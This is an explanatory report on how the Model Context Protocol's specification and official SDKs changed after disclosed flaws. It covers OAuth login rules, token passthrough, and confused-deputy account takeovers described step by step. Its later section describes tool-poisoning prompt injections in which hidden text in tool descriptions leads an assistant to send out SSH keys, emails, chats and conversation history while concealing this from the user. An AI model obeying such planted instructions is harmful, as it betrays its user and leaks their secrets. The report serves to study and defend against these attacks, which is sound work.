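# How disclosed flaws changed the Model Context Protocol specification and its official SDKs

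## How the protocol works and how a flaw can change it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives AI applications a common way to use outside tools and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in November 2024. A developer who wants an AI assistant to read a calendar or search a database can write one MCP server, and any application that supports the protocol can then use it. The standard is a written specification. The MCP project also maintains official software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for various programming languages that developers use to build MCP software.

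The specification has appeared in five versions, and the later ones contain many security rules that the first one lacked. Over the same period, researchers disclosed a long series of flaws in MCP software. Some of the new rules were responses to these flaws, but not all. Telling which ones were requires some knowledge of what the parts of the system send each other, who decides on the rules, and how a rule reaches the software that people run.

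### One tool call

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in Seattle. The assistant is the host, MCP's name for the whole AI application. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are hosts. The weather data comes from a server, a program that offers data and tools (functions the model can call). The client is the component inside the host that communicates with the server over MCP. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client for each server, enforces the user's consent and does not share the full conversation with servers. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

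Before the user types anything, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with each tool's name, plain-language description and expected inputs, according to the Model Context Protocol introduction for developers. The host merges the lists from all connected servers into one registry and gives it to the model. When the user asks the question about Seattle, the model reads it together with the descriptions and picks a tool, here `get_weather` with the location "Seattle, WA". The model only produces text that names the tool and the input, and the host decides what to do with that text.

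If the host goes ahead, the client sends a `tools/call` request. The sample request in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) is about twenty lines of structured text with a request number, the tool's name and input, the protocol version and the client's name. The server runs its code and returns a result, the host adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its answer. Whoever wrote the server therefore controls two texts that the model reads, the tool's description and its result.

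The protocol supports the user's approval less than any other step. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) rules for tools, a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, but hosts may design that step as they like. The first version's principles, in Model Context Protocol (2024), were worded more strongly. They state that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but then add that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. The Model Context Protocol overview on the official site contains both statements too. The protocol cannot enforce consent because a `tools/call` request looks the same to the server whether or not the host asked anyone.

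The client and server exchange messages in one of two standard ways. With the stdio transport, the client launches the server as a program on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text through that program's standard input and output, as the Model Context Protocol page on stdio describes. Adding such a server means giving the host a command to run on the user's computer. With Streamable HTTP, which remote servers and some local ones use, the server runs independently at a web address and the client sends each message as a separate web request. Until July 2026, the client and server first performed a handshake and could then share a session. The fifth version removed both, so every request now carries all the information needed to process it.

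### One login

An MCP server that reads email needs permission to open a particular user's account, while a weather server can answer anyone. MCP handles this permission with OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets an application get limited access to a user's account at another service without learning the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes login optional and covers only web-based transports. Servers on the stdio transport should get their credentials from the environment of the machine they run on.

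The Model Context Protocol tutorial *Understanding Authorization in MCP* walks through a login with a small test server that can add and multiply numbers. The test server is the resource server, which accepts access tokens and returns something in exchange. Keycloak, an open-source login service, is the authorization server, which issues the tokens.

The client's first request carries no token, so the server refuses it with status code 401 and points to a document that names its authorization server. The client then fetches a second document from the authorization server, which gives that server's issuer identifier, the page where users log in and the address where clients get tokens.

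Next, client registration lets the authorization server identify the client. A developer can register the client by hand in advance. Under Dynamic Client Registration, the client sends its name and return address and immediately receives an identifier. A third method, the Client ID Metadata Document, uses a web address as the identifier, and the authorization server reads the client's description at that address. The project now prefers this third method and deprecated Dynamic Client Registration in July 2026.

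The client can now open a browser window in which the user logs in and approves the access. The authorization server does not send the token back through the browser. It sends an authorization code, a string that the client exchanges for a token in a separate request. Other software might intercept the code on its way, and PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects against that in four steps:

1. Before opening the browser, the client invents a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it secret.
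2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the verifier and sends only this hash, the challenge, with the login request.
3. When it exchanges the code for a token, it sends the verifier as well.
4. The authorization server hashes the verifier and issues the token only if the result equals the challenge.

An attacker who steals the authorization code and even the challenge cannot recover the verifier, because there is no practical way to reverse SHA-256. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use PKCE and to refuse any authorization server whose metadata does not show support for it.

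The tutorial includes a decoded access token. Its issuer is the Keycloak installation. Its audience, the service the token is meant for, is the address of the test server. Its scope, which defines what the holder may do there, is `mcp:tools`. The token expires after 60 seconds. The client attaches it to every request. An MCP server must check that it is the token's audience and must reject tokens meant for any other service. If the token is genuine but its scope is too narrow, the server should respond with the code 403 and the required scope, and the client can ask the user for the additional permission.

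For a token to have the right audience, the client has to name the MCP server in a field called `resource`, both when it requests the login and when it requests the token. Clients must send this field even to authorization servers that ignore it. The protection therefore depends on the authorization server, which the MCP project doesn't control. Even the tutorial's Keycloak setup writes one fixed audience into every token, with a warning that production systems should take the audience from the client's request.

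### Who writes the specification

Two lead maintainers and six other core maintainers steer the specification, according to the Model Context Protocol governance rules. The leads are David Soria Parra, who invented the protocol with Justin Spahr-Summers, and Den Delimarsky, who worked at Anthropic when he took the role in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. Maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. The Model Context Protocol blog presented the donation as a guarantee of vendor-neutral governance. A Linux Foundation entity must approve amendments to the governance rules, but the maintainers still make the technical decisions, and the leads can veto any decision.

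Most substantial changes now start as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). The Model Context Protocol (2025) governance announcement introduced this procedure in July 2025. Under the current Model Context Protocol guidelines, the proposal's author first persuades a working group to sponsor the idea and builds a working prototype. The core maintainers, including the leads, then vote over seven days. More than half of all eligible voters must vote in favour, so if eight are eligible, a proposal needs five votes even when some are absent. After acceptance, the author writes the specification text. If the change affects observable behaviour, someone must also add a test to the project's conformance suite, with a file that matches each MUST and SHOULD to a check or gives the reason for leaving it out.

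A SEP must have sections on motivation, rationale and security implications, so an author responding to a disclosed flaw can name it there. The first three versions predate this procedure. Their changes went through ordinary pull requests (edits proposed on GitHub), which can include a long explanation or almost none. Some later changes, including the deprecation of Dynamic Client Registration, were also made this way.

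The project names each version after its date. Login rules first appear in the March 2025 changelog and come up again in each later one, including those for November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Version | Weeks since the last | Main changes that bear on security |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | – | Consent principles; no login framework |
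| 26 March 2025 | 20 | OAuth login; Streamable HTTP; labels for read-only and destructive tools |
| 18 June 2025 | 12 | MCP servers become resource servers; clients must name the server a token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | 23 | Permissions requested step by step; new ways to find the authorization server; requests that send the user to a web address |
| 28 July 2026 | 35 | No sessions; issuer checks; credentials tied to one authorization server |

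The maintainers have since adopted a six-month cycle, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of November 2026 targets 30 March 2027 for the next version.

### From a rule to running software

The capitalised words in the specification take their meanings from RFC 2119, a 1997 document on the wording of internet standards. In Northwestern University's restatement, *Requirement Levels*, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD allows an implementer to do something else for a valid reason after weighing the consequences. The rules for Streamable HTTP use both. A server MUST check the Origin header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request, and when it runs locally it SHOULD accept connections only from its own machine. By the usual convention, only the capitalised forms have this force, so the lower-case "must" in the consent principles is less binding than it seems.

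Even a MUST in the specification stops no attack until someone writes the check into an SDK, client and server developers adopt the new release, and server operators install it. The July 2026 version shows this sequence at its fastest. The maintainers locked the text on 21 May and left ten weeks for SDK and client developers to test it, according to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate. On 28 July, the four SDKs then in the project's top support tier (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#) were ready, and the Rust SDK was in beta. That same day, Anthropic wrote in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that support was still rolling out across its products. The SEP guidelines do not require any official SDK to implement a proposal before that proposal is final.

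Even an updated SDK may leave a required check to the server's developer. In the TypeScript version of the login tutorial, the developer writes the function that contains the audience check, using a helper from the SDK. If the developer leaves out those few lines, the server violates a MUST in the specification but still works with every honest client.

Many people would have to act. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the four top-tier SDKs. On the same day, Anthropic reported more than 400 million monthly SDK downloads, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so these figures are not counts of users or servers. Anthropic's directory for Claude listed over 950 MCP servers. Because so much software depends on the SDKs, changing an SDK's default behavior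 can protect developers who have never read the specification.

### Advisories and CVE numbers

When maintainers fix a flaw in an SDK, they normally publish a security advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions and the first fixed one. Many flaws also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which consists of a year and a serial number and lets people confirm that they are talking about the same flaw. The CVE programme authorises software makers, GitHub and other organisations to assign these numbers. Databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database score severity separately, and OSV, an open-source vulnerability database, matches flaws to particular releases of a library.

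The CVE system suits products better than standards. A bug in the Python SDK has specific affected versions and a version that fixes it, but a weakness in MCP's design doesn't. If a design weakness gets a CVE number at all, the number often covers only one product in which somebody demonstrated it. Maintainers can also deny that a reported behaviour is a flaw, and some behaviours are already excluded under the project's security policy. The number of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how much pressure disclosures put on the specification.

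### Grading the link between a disclosure and a change

The link between a disclosure and a change can be documented, probable or unshown. It is documented if the disclosure is given as a reason in the change itself or by the people who made it. It is probable if no such statement exists but the change came after the disclosure and fixes the same flaw. It is unshown if only the subject or the date matches, though a link may still exist. For SDK patches, the link is often documented because the advisory names the release that fixes the flaw. For the specification, one has to look through changelogs, SEPs and discussions.

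A change's stated purpose is not enough to document a link to a disclosed flaw. According to the June 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the `resource` field is meant to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, but the entry cites no disclosure. The maintainers may have had a particular report in mind, or they may have known the OAuth literature. RFC 8707, the standard that defines the field, dates from 2020, more than four years before MCP existed.

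The order of dates is even weaker evidence that a disclosure caused a change. Between 12 and 35 weeks passed from one version to the next, and disclosures are so frequent in this field that almost any new rule will follow some report on the same subject. A version's publication date also comes well after its rules are decided, so a flaw that became public in June 2026 can hardly have prompted a rule in a text locked on 21 May. Researchers commonly report a flaw to maintainers privately and publish it once a fix is out, so a change can come before the public disclosure of the flaw that caused it. A change can also close a security hole when it was made mainly for other reasons. Removing sessions eliminated an identifier that an attacker could steal, but in their announcement the maintainers credited the change to developers who wanted servers that were more reliable and easier to scale.

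## From no login rules to a ban on passing tokens through, November 2024 to June 2025

The first version of MCP had no rules for logging in. Developers who put a server online could protect it however they liked, as Dhamsania (2026) explains in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*. This mattered less at first because users downloaded servers and ran them on their own machines, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*. A local server can read a password or an API key from its own settings.

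In *Authentication*, an early discussion on the project's GitHub page, one participant said logins were essentially solved for local servers but saw no agreed format for the credentials remote servers would need. Someone from the project admitted that its developers had not thought about the matter enough to put anything into the specification, then sketched a scheme but worried that it looked suspiciously like OAuth. Another participant proposed treating an MCP server as a "resource provider" and using OAuth for the rest, and someone from Auth0, a company that sells login services, agreed. The project adopted that idea in June 2025, after trying a different approach.

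### The March 2025 framework

The Model Context Protocol gained its first login rules on 26 March 2025 through pull request (PR) 133, according to its changelog. Login stayed optional, but where a server required it, the rules called for OAuth 2.1, with PKCE for every client and encrypted connections to the login pages.

To find the authorization server, a client had to remove everything after the domain name from the MCP server's address and look for the login metadata there. For a server at `api.example.com/v1/mcp`, the metadata had to be at `api.example.com`. If the client found none, it had to try the default paths `/authorize`, `/token` and `/register` on the same domain. A note in the specification allowed the authorization server to be a separate service, but a client had nowhere else to look for it. So a developer who only wanted to offer a calendar tool also had to run a login service,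 or something that behaved like one.

The framework's "third-party authorization" let developers use an existing login service. The MCP server sent the user to a service such as Google, received Google's token and kept it, then issued its own token to the client. The MCP server was thus an authorization server to the client and an ordinary OAuth client to Google. The rules included instructions to validate return addresses and to "consider" the security implications of chaining tokens in this way, but they did not require a server to check a token's audience.

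### Why developers objected

Objections came within days, and on 3 April Parecki (2025), in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, addressed a complaint he had seen in several places, that it was too much to ask every MCP server to be a login service as well. Aaron Parecki is Director of Identity Standards at Okta, which sells login services, and takes part in the working group that writes the OAuth standards. He pointed out that OAuth had kept the authorization server and the resource server separate for over a decade, and that MCP's discovery rule was the main thing forcing MCP servers to combine them.

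His remedy was for each MCP server to publish a document naming its authorization server, which could then be hosted anywhere. Clients now read this document early in every MCP login. The standard behind it, Protected Resource Metadata, became RFC 9728 later that month.

But Parecki did not want MCP servers to accept whatever tokens a company's login service already issued. He thought giving a client a token that worked at both the MCP server and the company's ordinary API was a bad idea, and he cited the OAuth security guidance in RFC 9700, which recommends restricting each token to one resource server. His model was PayPal, whose MCP server had its own addresses for login and tokens but sent users straight to PayPal's normal login page.

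Den Delimarsky, then an outside contributor and now a lead maintainer, had run into similar problems while trying to connect MCP to GitHub and to Microsoft's Entra ID. He argued in *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, on den.dev, that most developers are not security experts and should not have to build OAuth from scratch. He traced his proposal to two public issues. Issue 205 was a request to treat the MCP server as a resource server. Issue 195 was a request to let clients learn about the login from the server's refusal message instead of only from a metadata document.

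Delimarsky, whose GitHub name is localden, opened the proposal as PR 284 on 7 April (localden, 2025, *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers*). Its stated goal was to simplify how developers protect their servers. Further down, it listed better protection against rogue servers that hijack credentials as one of the benefits. Identity specialists from several companies reviewed it for two weeks, and David Soria Parra closed it on 23 April. He and others had split the work into smaller steps. The first, PR 338, was merged that day, and security recommendations were to follow.

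PR 338 defined MCP servers as resource servers. The June 2025 specification requires each server that uses the login framework to publish Protected Resource Metadata naming at least one authorization server, and requires clients to use that metadata. The project had reversed its March design in exactly four weeks, but it did not release the new version until 18 June. The Python SDK followed with *MCP server separation into Authorization Server (AS) and Resource Server (RS) roles*, a change by ihrpr and Carleton that cites PR 338 in its title and touched 20 files.

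den.dev's *The New MCP Authorization Specification* explains that clients still needed a way to register with the login service. If that service did not support Dynamic Client Registration, the developer could have clients use an identifier registered in advance or let the MCP server handle registration. The second option again left the server doing part of an authorization server's job.

### Naming the intended server

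Once an MCP server could point to any login service, a malicious server could point to one that belonged to someone else. Delimarsky described this problem during the review of PR 284 and credited it to another contributor, Will Bartlett.

Suppose a user has connected an unofficial Spotify server, which an attacker secretly runs. The server refuses the client's first request, names Google as its login service and asks for permission to read files in Google Drive. The client opens Google's real login page. If the user approves, Google issues a Drive token, and the client sends it to the attacker's server.

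The `resource` field shows Google that a request for Drive access is for an unofficial Spotify server, so Google can refuse it.

Reviewers doubted that this would be enough. Nate Barbettini asked why MCP should require a field that OAuth 2.1 leaves optional and many authorization servers ignore. Another reviewer suggested a stricter default, under which clients would use only login services on the same origin as the MCP server, much as browsers separate websites by origin. That would have blocked the attack even if the login service ignored the field. But, as a further comment noted, it would also have cut off MCP servers that rely on an outside provider such as Okta. Allowing servers to use outside providers was one of the main reasons for splitting the roles.

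The draft in PR 284 required clients to send the field. A later draft, in a commit by Model Context Protocol, only recommended sending it, and only where the authorization server supported it. PR 734 then made it mandatory again. The Model Context Protocol changelog mentions no disclosure, but Delimarsky wrote in den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* that a recent issue in the MCP repository had highlighted a potential phishing problem.

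His example is a travel server. A user copies an address from a web page without noticing that a capital I has replaced the l in "travel". The impostor server at that address has copied the real server's metadata, including the name of its authorization server. The user therefore logs in at the real authorization server, but the client sends the token to the impostor, which can use it at the real travel server.

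The `resource` field blocks the last step. The client derives the value from the address it actually used, and the impostor cannot make the client send a different value. An authorization server that honours the field will either issue a token for the misspelt address or refuse to issue one. The real travel server must then reject a token with the wrong audience.

The link between a disclosure and the `resource` rule is therefore documented, but the disclosure was a public issue about a possible attack, and Delimarsky mentions no victim.

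He also called the measure a "best-effort" mitigation, because it depends on the authorization server honouring the field. In *Phishing/Audience Mix-Up Mitigation for Resources*, mcguinness told the OAuth working group that an authorization server without support for the field silently issues a token for its default audience, and the client cannot read the token to check. In the Spotify scenario, this would defeat the protection completely. The rule that servers must check the audience does not help there, because the attacker runs the server that would do the checking.

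The Internet-Draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025) addresses the gap, noting that RFC 8707 does not require the authorization server to confirm which resource a token is for. Login services have also been slow to add the field. The login provider WorkOS announced support for MCP clients in *Resource indicators for MCP Auth* (2026) on 13 May 2026, almost eleven months after the field became mandatory for clients.

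### One token for two services

The `resource` field limits what a malicious server can collect. Token passthrough, a bad practice among non-malicious servers, means accepting a token that was issued for another service and forwarding it to that service.

Suppose a company stores documents in a service called Files API and runs an MCP server, Docs MCP, that lets an assistant search them. Ana, an employee, also uses a printing app that holds token F, an access token for her documents. The token's audience is Files API.

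If Docs MCP allows passthrough, it accepts F from anyone who sends it, without checking the token's audience. It then copies F into its own request to Files API, which recognises the token and returns Ana's documents. This takes the developer little work because Docs MCP needs no login system of its own.

A thief who steals F from the printing app can send it to Docs MCP and use the company's own server as a relay. Files API may trust the request more because it comes from that server, or may be designed on the assumption that Docs MCP has already checked the token. Files API's logs may point to the printing app, so an investigator could start in the wrong place.

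Passthrough weakens Docs MCP's own limits even if nobody steals a token. If Docs MCP hides the payroll folder or allows only a hundred searches an hour, a client that holds F can avoid that restriction by calling Files API directly.

Under the June rules there have to be two tokens:

1. The client obtains token M, whose audience is Docs MCP.
2. Docs MCP accepts M. It answers token F with the code 401.
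3. To fetch the documents, Docs MCP acts as a client of Files API and uses a separate token, D, which the authorization server for Files API has issued to it.

Token M does not work at Files API, and D never reaches Ana's client. The thief who has F can no longer use it through Docs MCP, but can still try it directly at Files API because MCP cannot control that service.

A reviewer of PR 284, whose team hosts many MCP servers at Higress, pointed out a drawback of the ban. The reviewer objected to a draft sentence that forbade clients to hold tokens for third-party APIs. If servers must hold the tokens, a break-in at the hosting company exposes everyone's, whereas servers that only pass along tokens kept by clients have none stored to steal. The reviewer wanted a SHOULD NOT instead of the MUST NOT. Delimarsky replied that guarding a server and reaching an API behind it were two different problems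 and that the second needed its own solution.

The objection was fair, since Docs MCP in the example holds D along with every other employee's tokens. The final text still kept an absolute rule, but it now applied to the server, which must not pass on a token it received from a client. A later disclosure concerned an official SDK that lacked the audience check.

### The confused deputy

With passthrough forbidden, a server that uses another company's API must deal directly with that company's login service. Many developers build a proxy for this, like the March framework's third-party flow and Parecki's PayPal example. A proxy can become a confused deputy, a trusted intermediary that uses its authority on an attacker's behalf.

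The attack has four preconditions. The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the outside login service, whichever MCP client is asking. It lets any MCP client register itself. The outside service remembers a user's consent in a browser cookie. And the proxy does not ask the user about each new client. Glama's *Security Best Practices*, a copy of the page that accompanied the June version, describes the attack in eight steps. For Docs MCP, registered with the login service of Files API as `docs-mcp`, it runs as follows:

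1. Ana connects her assistant to Docs MCP. The Files login service asks whether `docs-mcp` may read her documents, and she agrees. The service stores a cookie in her browser that records her consent.
2. An attacker registers a new client with Docs MCP and gives the attacker's own website as its return address.
3. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. Ana clicks. Docs MCP forwards her browser to the Files login service, again under the name `docs-mcp`.
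5. The login service finds the cookie, skips its question and returns an authorization code to Docs MCP.
6. Docs MCP exchanges that code for a Files token. It then creates an authorization code of its own and sends it to the return address of the client that started the login, which is the attacker's website.
7. The attacker exchanges this second code for an MCP token and can now read Ana's documents through Docs MCP.

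None of the other protections stops this. PKCE ties a code to the client that started the login, which here is the attacker's. The audience check also passes, because the attacker's token is for Docs MCP. The problem is that Ana consented to `docs-mcp`, and that name now covers a client she has never heard of.

The June text addressed this in one sentence, under which a proxy with a fixed client ID MUST obtain the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before forwarding the user to the outside login service. In the example, Docs MCP would have to stop at step 4 and ask Ana to approve the new client. The sentence did not specify what the consent request had to contain or how the proxy should keep track of the answer.

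### Design review or incidents?

The Security Best Practices page appeared with the June version and grew out of the follow-ups that Soria Parra had promised on 23 April. Its first two subjects were the confused deputy and token passthrough. The draft already covered the confused deputy when a Model Context Protocol commit added a section on passthrough. By the release, the page also had a section on stolen session identifiers.

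The same commit made the argument against passthrough more careful. An earlier draft of the login rules had stated that passthrough brings the confused deputy risk and had listed further dangers, such as attackers moving from one connected service to another. The new wording included only the claim that passthrough can "potentially cause" the confused deputy problem. Whoever made the change was correcting an overstatement and reasoning about what might go wrong, and the draft cites no actual incident.

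| Rule of June 2025 | Reason on record | Link to a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers are resource servers | Too much work and risk for developers; issues 205 and 195 | Unshown |
| Clients send the `resource` field | A public issue about phishing | Documented, for a possible attack |
| Servers reject and never forward tokens issued for others | Established OAuth guidance; the authors' own list of risks | Unshown |
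| Proxies ask for consent to each client | The authors' own description of the attack | Unshown |

The public record therefore suggests that the changes came from design review. Reviewers based their arguments on hypothetical servers and existing OAuth standards. The closest thing to a report from practice came on 29 April, when a company that ran an MCP server warned in the PR 284 thread that attackers could set up fake copies of it. On release day, Parecki (2025) thanked the contributors for making the login rules more compatible with existing OAuth systems, a description that does not suggest an emergency repair. Several of the best-known MCP flaws became public only after 18 June. The maintainers may have received private reports before then, but no one mentions one in these discussions.

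The June 2025 text already had basic rules against audience confusion and confused-deputy failures, and the known takeovers of deployed servers came to light afterwards. Later accounts can give the impression that the rules came from such failures. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation the day after the July 2026 release, Dissanayaka (2026) attributes that version's stricter requirements to lessons from both problems, which may be right for the 2026 changes.

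### Account takeovers in deployed servers

In July and August 2025, the security company Obsidian Security reported a series of these takeovers to the companies that ran the servers. The companies fixed the flaws in late September. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* also explains why so many servers were exposed. Of 660 authorization servers tested, only 27, about 4%, supported Dynamic Client Registration. A company whose login service lacked this support could not rely on MCP clients to register themselves with it. Many companies built a proxy to handle registration, and the specification's ban on token passthrough was a further reason to do so.

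One of these servers, which Obsidian Security does not name, never asked for consent. The company's login service treated the proxy as a trusted client and had switched off its own consent screen, so the attack worked after one click on a prepared link, even without a cookie from an earlier visit. The server also broke the passthrough ban because its MCP token contained the victim's username and access key, which an attacker could use to reach the company's internal API without the MCP server.

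The payment company Square's MCP server showed a consent page for each client, as the June sentence required, but the researchers still got past it. The attacker starts a login and approves the consent page. The server then redirects the attacker's browser to Square's main login service, but the attacker copies the address and sends it to the victim instead of following it. The victim's browser goes straight to the login service, which has an earlier consent on record and shows no prompt. The attacker receives the code. In a demonstration, the researchers used the resulting token to access merchant profiles, transaction histories and bank account details through Square's API.

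Square closed the report as a duplicate, so somebody else had found the flaw first. Square's initial fix restricted the return addresses that new clients could register. Clients registered before the fix kept their addresses, and the attack still worked with them.

The consent page failed because nothing ensured that the same person approved the client and finished the login. The usual remedy is the OAuth `state` value. After approval, the proxy generates a random string, stores it in that user's browser session and sends a copy with the login request. The string that comes back with the login must match the stored one. A victim who arrives through a copied link has no such session, so the proxy refuses to continue.

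Even this can fail if an attacker plants their own session cookie in the victim's browser, for instance from a hijacked subdomain of the same company. The researchers illustrated this with the website builder Wix. Because they simulated the hijacked subdomain on their own machine, they demonstrated a missing safeguard at Wix but not a complete attack. Sites can defend against this by starting the cookie's name with `__Host-`, because browsers accept such a cookie only from the exact host that will use it, not from a neighbouring subdomain.

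The official rules now include all these defences. The current Model Context Protocol page on best practices has replaced the single sentence of June 2025 with a long list, a change that Obsidian Security dates to 25 November 2025. A proxy must keep a register of the clients each user has approved. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the tokens. Consent cookies must carry the `__Host-` prefix. The list covers `state` in the most detail. The proxy must not set the cookie that holds `state` until the user has approved the client, because otherwise, according to the page, an attacker could bypass the consent screen.

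The takeovers probably led to this stricter rule. The new text followed the reports by three to four months, and it addresses both the Square bypass and the cookie trick that the researchers tried on Wix. But the page credits no one, and Obsidian Security notes the update without saying that its reports prompted it. Copies of the page filed under the June 2025 version now also contain the later text, which makes the rule look older than it is.

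The login rules changed less. A mid-2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol specification keeps the sentence about consent for each client almost word for word. The `state` check that Square's server lacked appears only on the best-practices page, which the same passage links to.

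## Hidden instructions in tool descriptions since April 2025

Login rules control who can reach a server's data, but not what the server writes in its tool descriptions. The host gives these descriptions to the model before the user has asked for anything. On 1 April 2025, six days after the release of MCP's second version, the security company Invariant Labs showed in *MCP Security Notification* (2025) that this text could make an assistant act against its user's interests.

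### Poisoned, changed and interfering tools

The demonstration used a tool that adds two numbers and also accepts a text input called `sidenote`. Its description contained a warning that the tool would fail unless the model first read two files on the user's computer and passed their contents as the side note. One file held the settings, often including credentials, for the user's other MCP servers. The other was a private SSH key, which can give access to remote machines. The description also contained instructions to keep this from the user and talk about arithmetic instead.

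In Cursor, a widely used AI code editor, the model complied. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input and hid the key completely. Invariant Labs named the attack "tool poisoning". It is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model reads while working on something else.

A server can change a tool's description after a user has approved the server, by sending a new one the next time the client requests `tools/list`. Reading the description before approval therefore helps only until it changes. Invariant Labs called this a "rug pull" and compared it to a known problem with the Python Package Index, where attackers have uploaded packages and added harmful code later.

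Because the host merges the tools of all connected servers into one registry, a description from one server can also change how the model uses another server's tools. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server with another addition tool. The addition tool's description included the claim that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Without needing to call the addition tool, the model then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

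A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined these techniques. A malicious server offered a "fact of the day" tool whose description was harmless when the user installed it. On the second launch, the server replaced the description with instructions to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's chat history. In the approval dialog, the message appeared to say only "Hi" because the rest was far to the right, after a long run of spaces, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the attack needed only the tool's description.

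Two days later the researchers added a version of the attack with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, which the model read when listing the user's chats. This leaked the user's contacts, but it took more work because the researchers had to make the message imitate the data format around it. They suspected that models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions.

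On 23 April another security company, Trail of Bits, described a quieter attack in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025). The poisoned description has no effect until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then sends the whole conversation so far to the attacker. An attacker could also choose a different trigger, such as the appearance of an API key.

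A later benchmark, MCPTox, tested 20 AI agents on this problem, using 1,312 malicious cases built around 45 live servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and every agent refused fewer than 3% of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but both it and o1-mini are now old models.

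### The wording of the rules

Invariant Labs called tool poisoning a fundamental flaw that needed fixes in the protocol, servers and clients. It recommended that clients show users the full tool descriptions, restrict the flow of data between servers, and pin each tool by storing a hash of its description and checking later copies against it. None of the five versions of the specification requires pinning, signed definitions or renewed approval after a change.

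| Version | Approval of calls | Trust in tool metadata | Changed tool lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | There "SHOULD always be a human in the loop"; hosts "must obtain explicit user consent" | No rule | Servers that declare `listChanged` "SHOULD send a notification" |
| March 2025 | Unchanged | Descriptions of tool behaviour "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server"; "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers" | Unchanged |
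| June 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| November 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| July 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Notification goes only to clients that have subscribed to it |

The March 2025 text, which Glama (2025) reproduces, already contains the line on untrusted descriptions. That version also introduced annotations and the stronger MUST rule about them, which remained in the Model Context Protocol rules for tools in June. Invariant Labs published its findings after the March release, so they cannot have prompted either rule.

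The MUST covers only `annotations`, not `description`, the field where Invariant Labs put its hidden instructions. The lower-case sentence in the overview may cover both fields. Neither sentence specifies what a client should do with untrusted text, and a client can hardly withhold the description from the model, which needs it to choose a tool.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) also lists what clients SHOULD do, and the list has barely changed since the first version. Clients should show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent data theft, and validate results before passing them to the model. The first recommendation addresses the weakness in Cursor's dialog and was in the specification five months before Invariant Labs exploited that weakness.

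The rule on changed lists relies on the server to report its own changes, so a malicious server can change its list without notifying the client. Even when the server does send a notification, the client only has to fetch the new list, and no rule requires it to show the user what changed.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) includes two additions that could have helped, though both were for caching. Servers must now state how long a tool list stays fresh, and they SHOULD return the tools in a consistent order, which makes two lists easier to compare. A Model Context Protocol proposal from the same period gives the example of a program that starts many short-lived agents, which could all reuse one copy of the list.

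In the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also recommends that clients add a server identifier to a tool's name when two servers offer tools with the same name, such as `search`. This does not prevent interference between servers. In both of Invariant Labs' demonstrations, the malicious description already referred to the other server's tool by a name that included a server identifier.

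### Four hints

The March 2025 version of the specification added tool annotations. Apart from a display title, these are four optional labels with cautious defaults, so a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive and connected to the outside world.

| Hint | Default | Meaning when true | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool changes nothing | Skip the confirmation |
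| `destructiveHint` | true | The tool may delete or overwrite data | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | false | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool interacts with outside systems | Check its output for untrusted content |

The server's developer sets these labels, and nobody verifies them. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's inventors, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint, treat it as untrusted by default and let each client decide how much weight to give it. This debate is the only recorded reason for the rule on untrusted annotations, so no link between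 the rule and any disclosure has been shown. The documentation of the official C# SDK is closer to Hosmer's position. Its page *Class ToolAnnotations* states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

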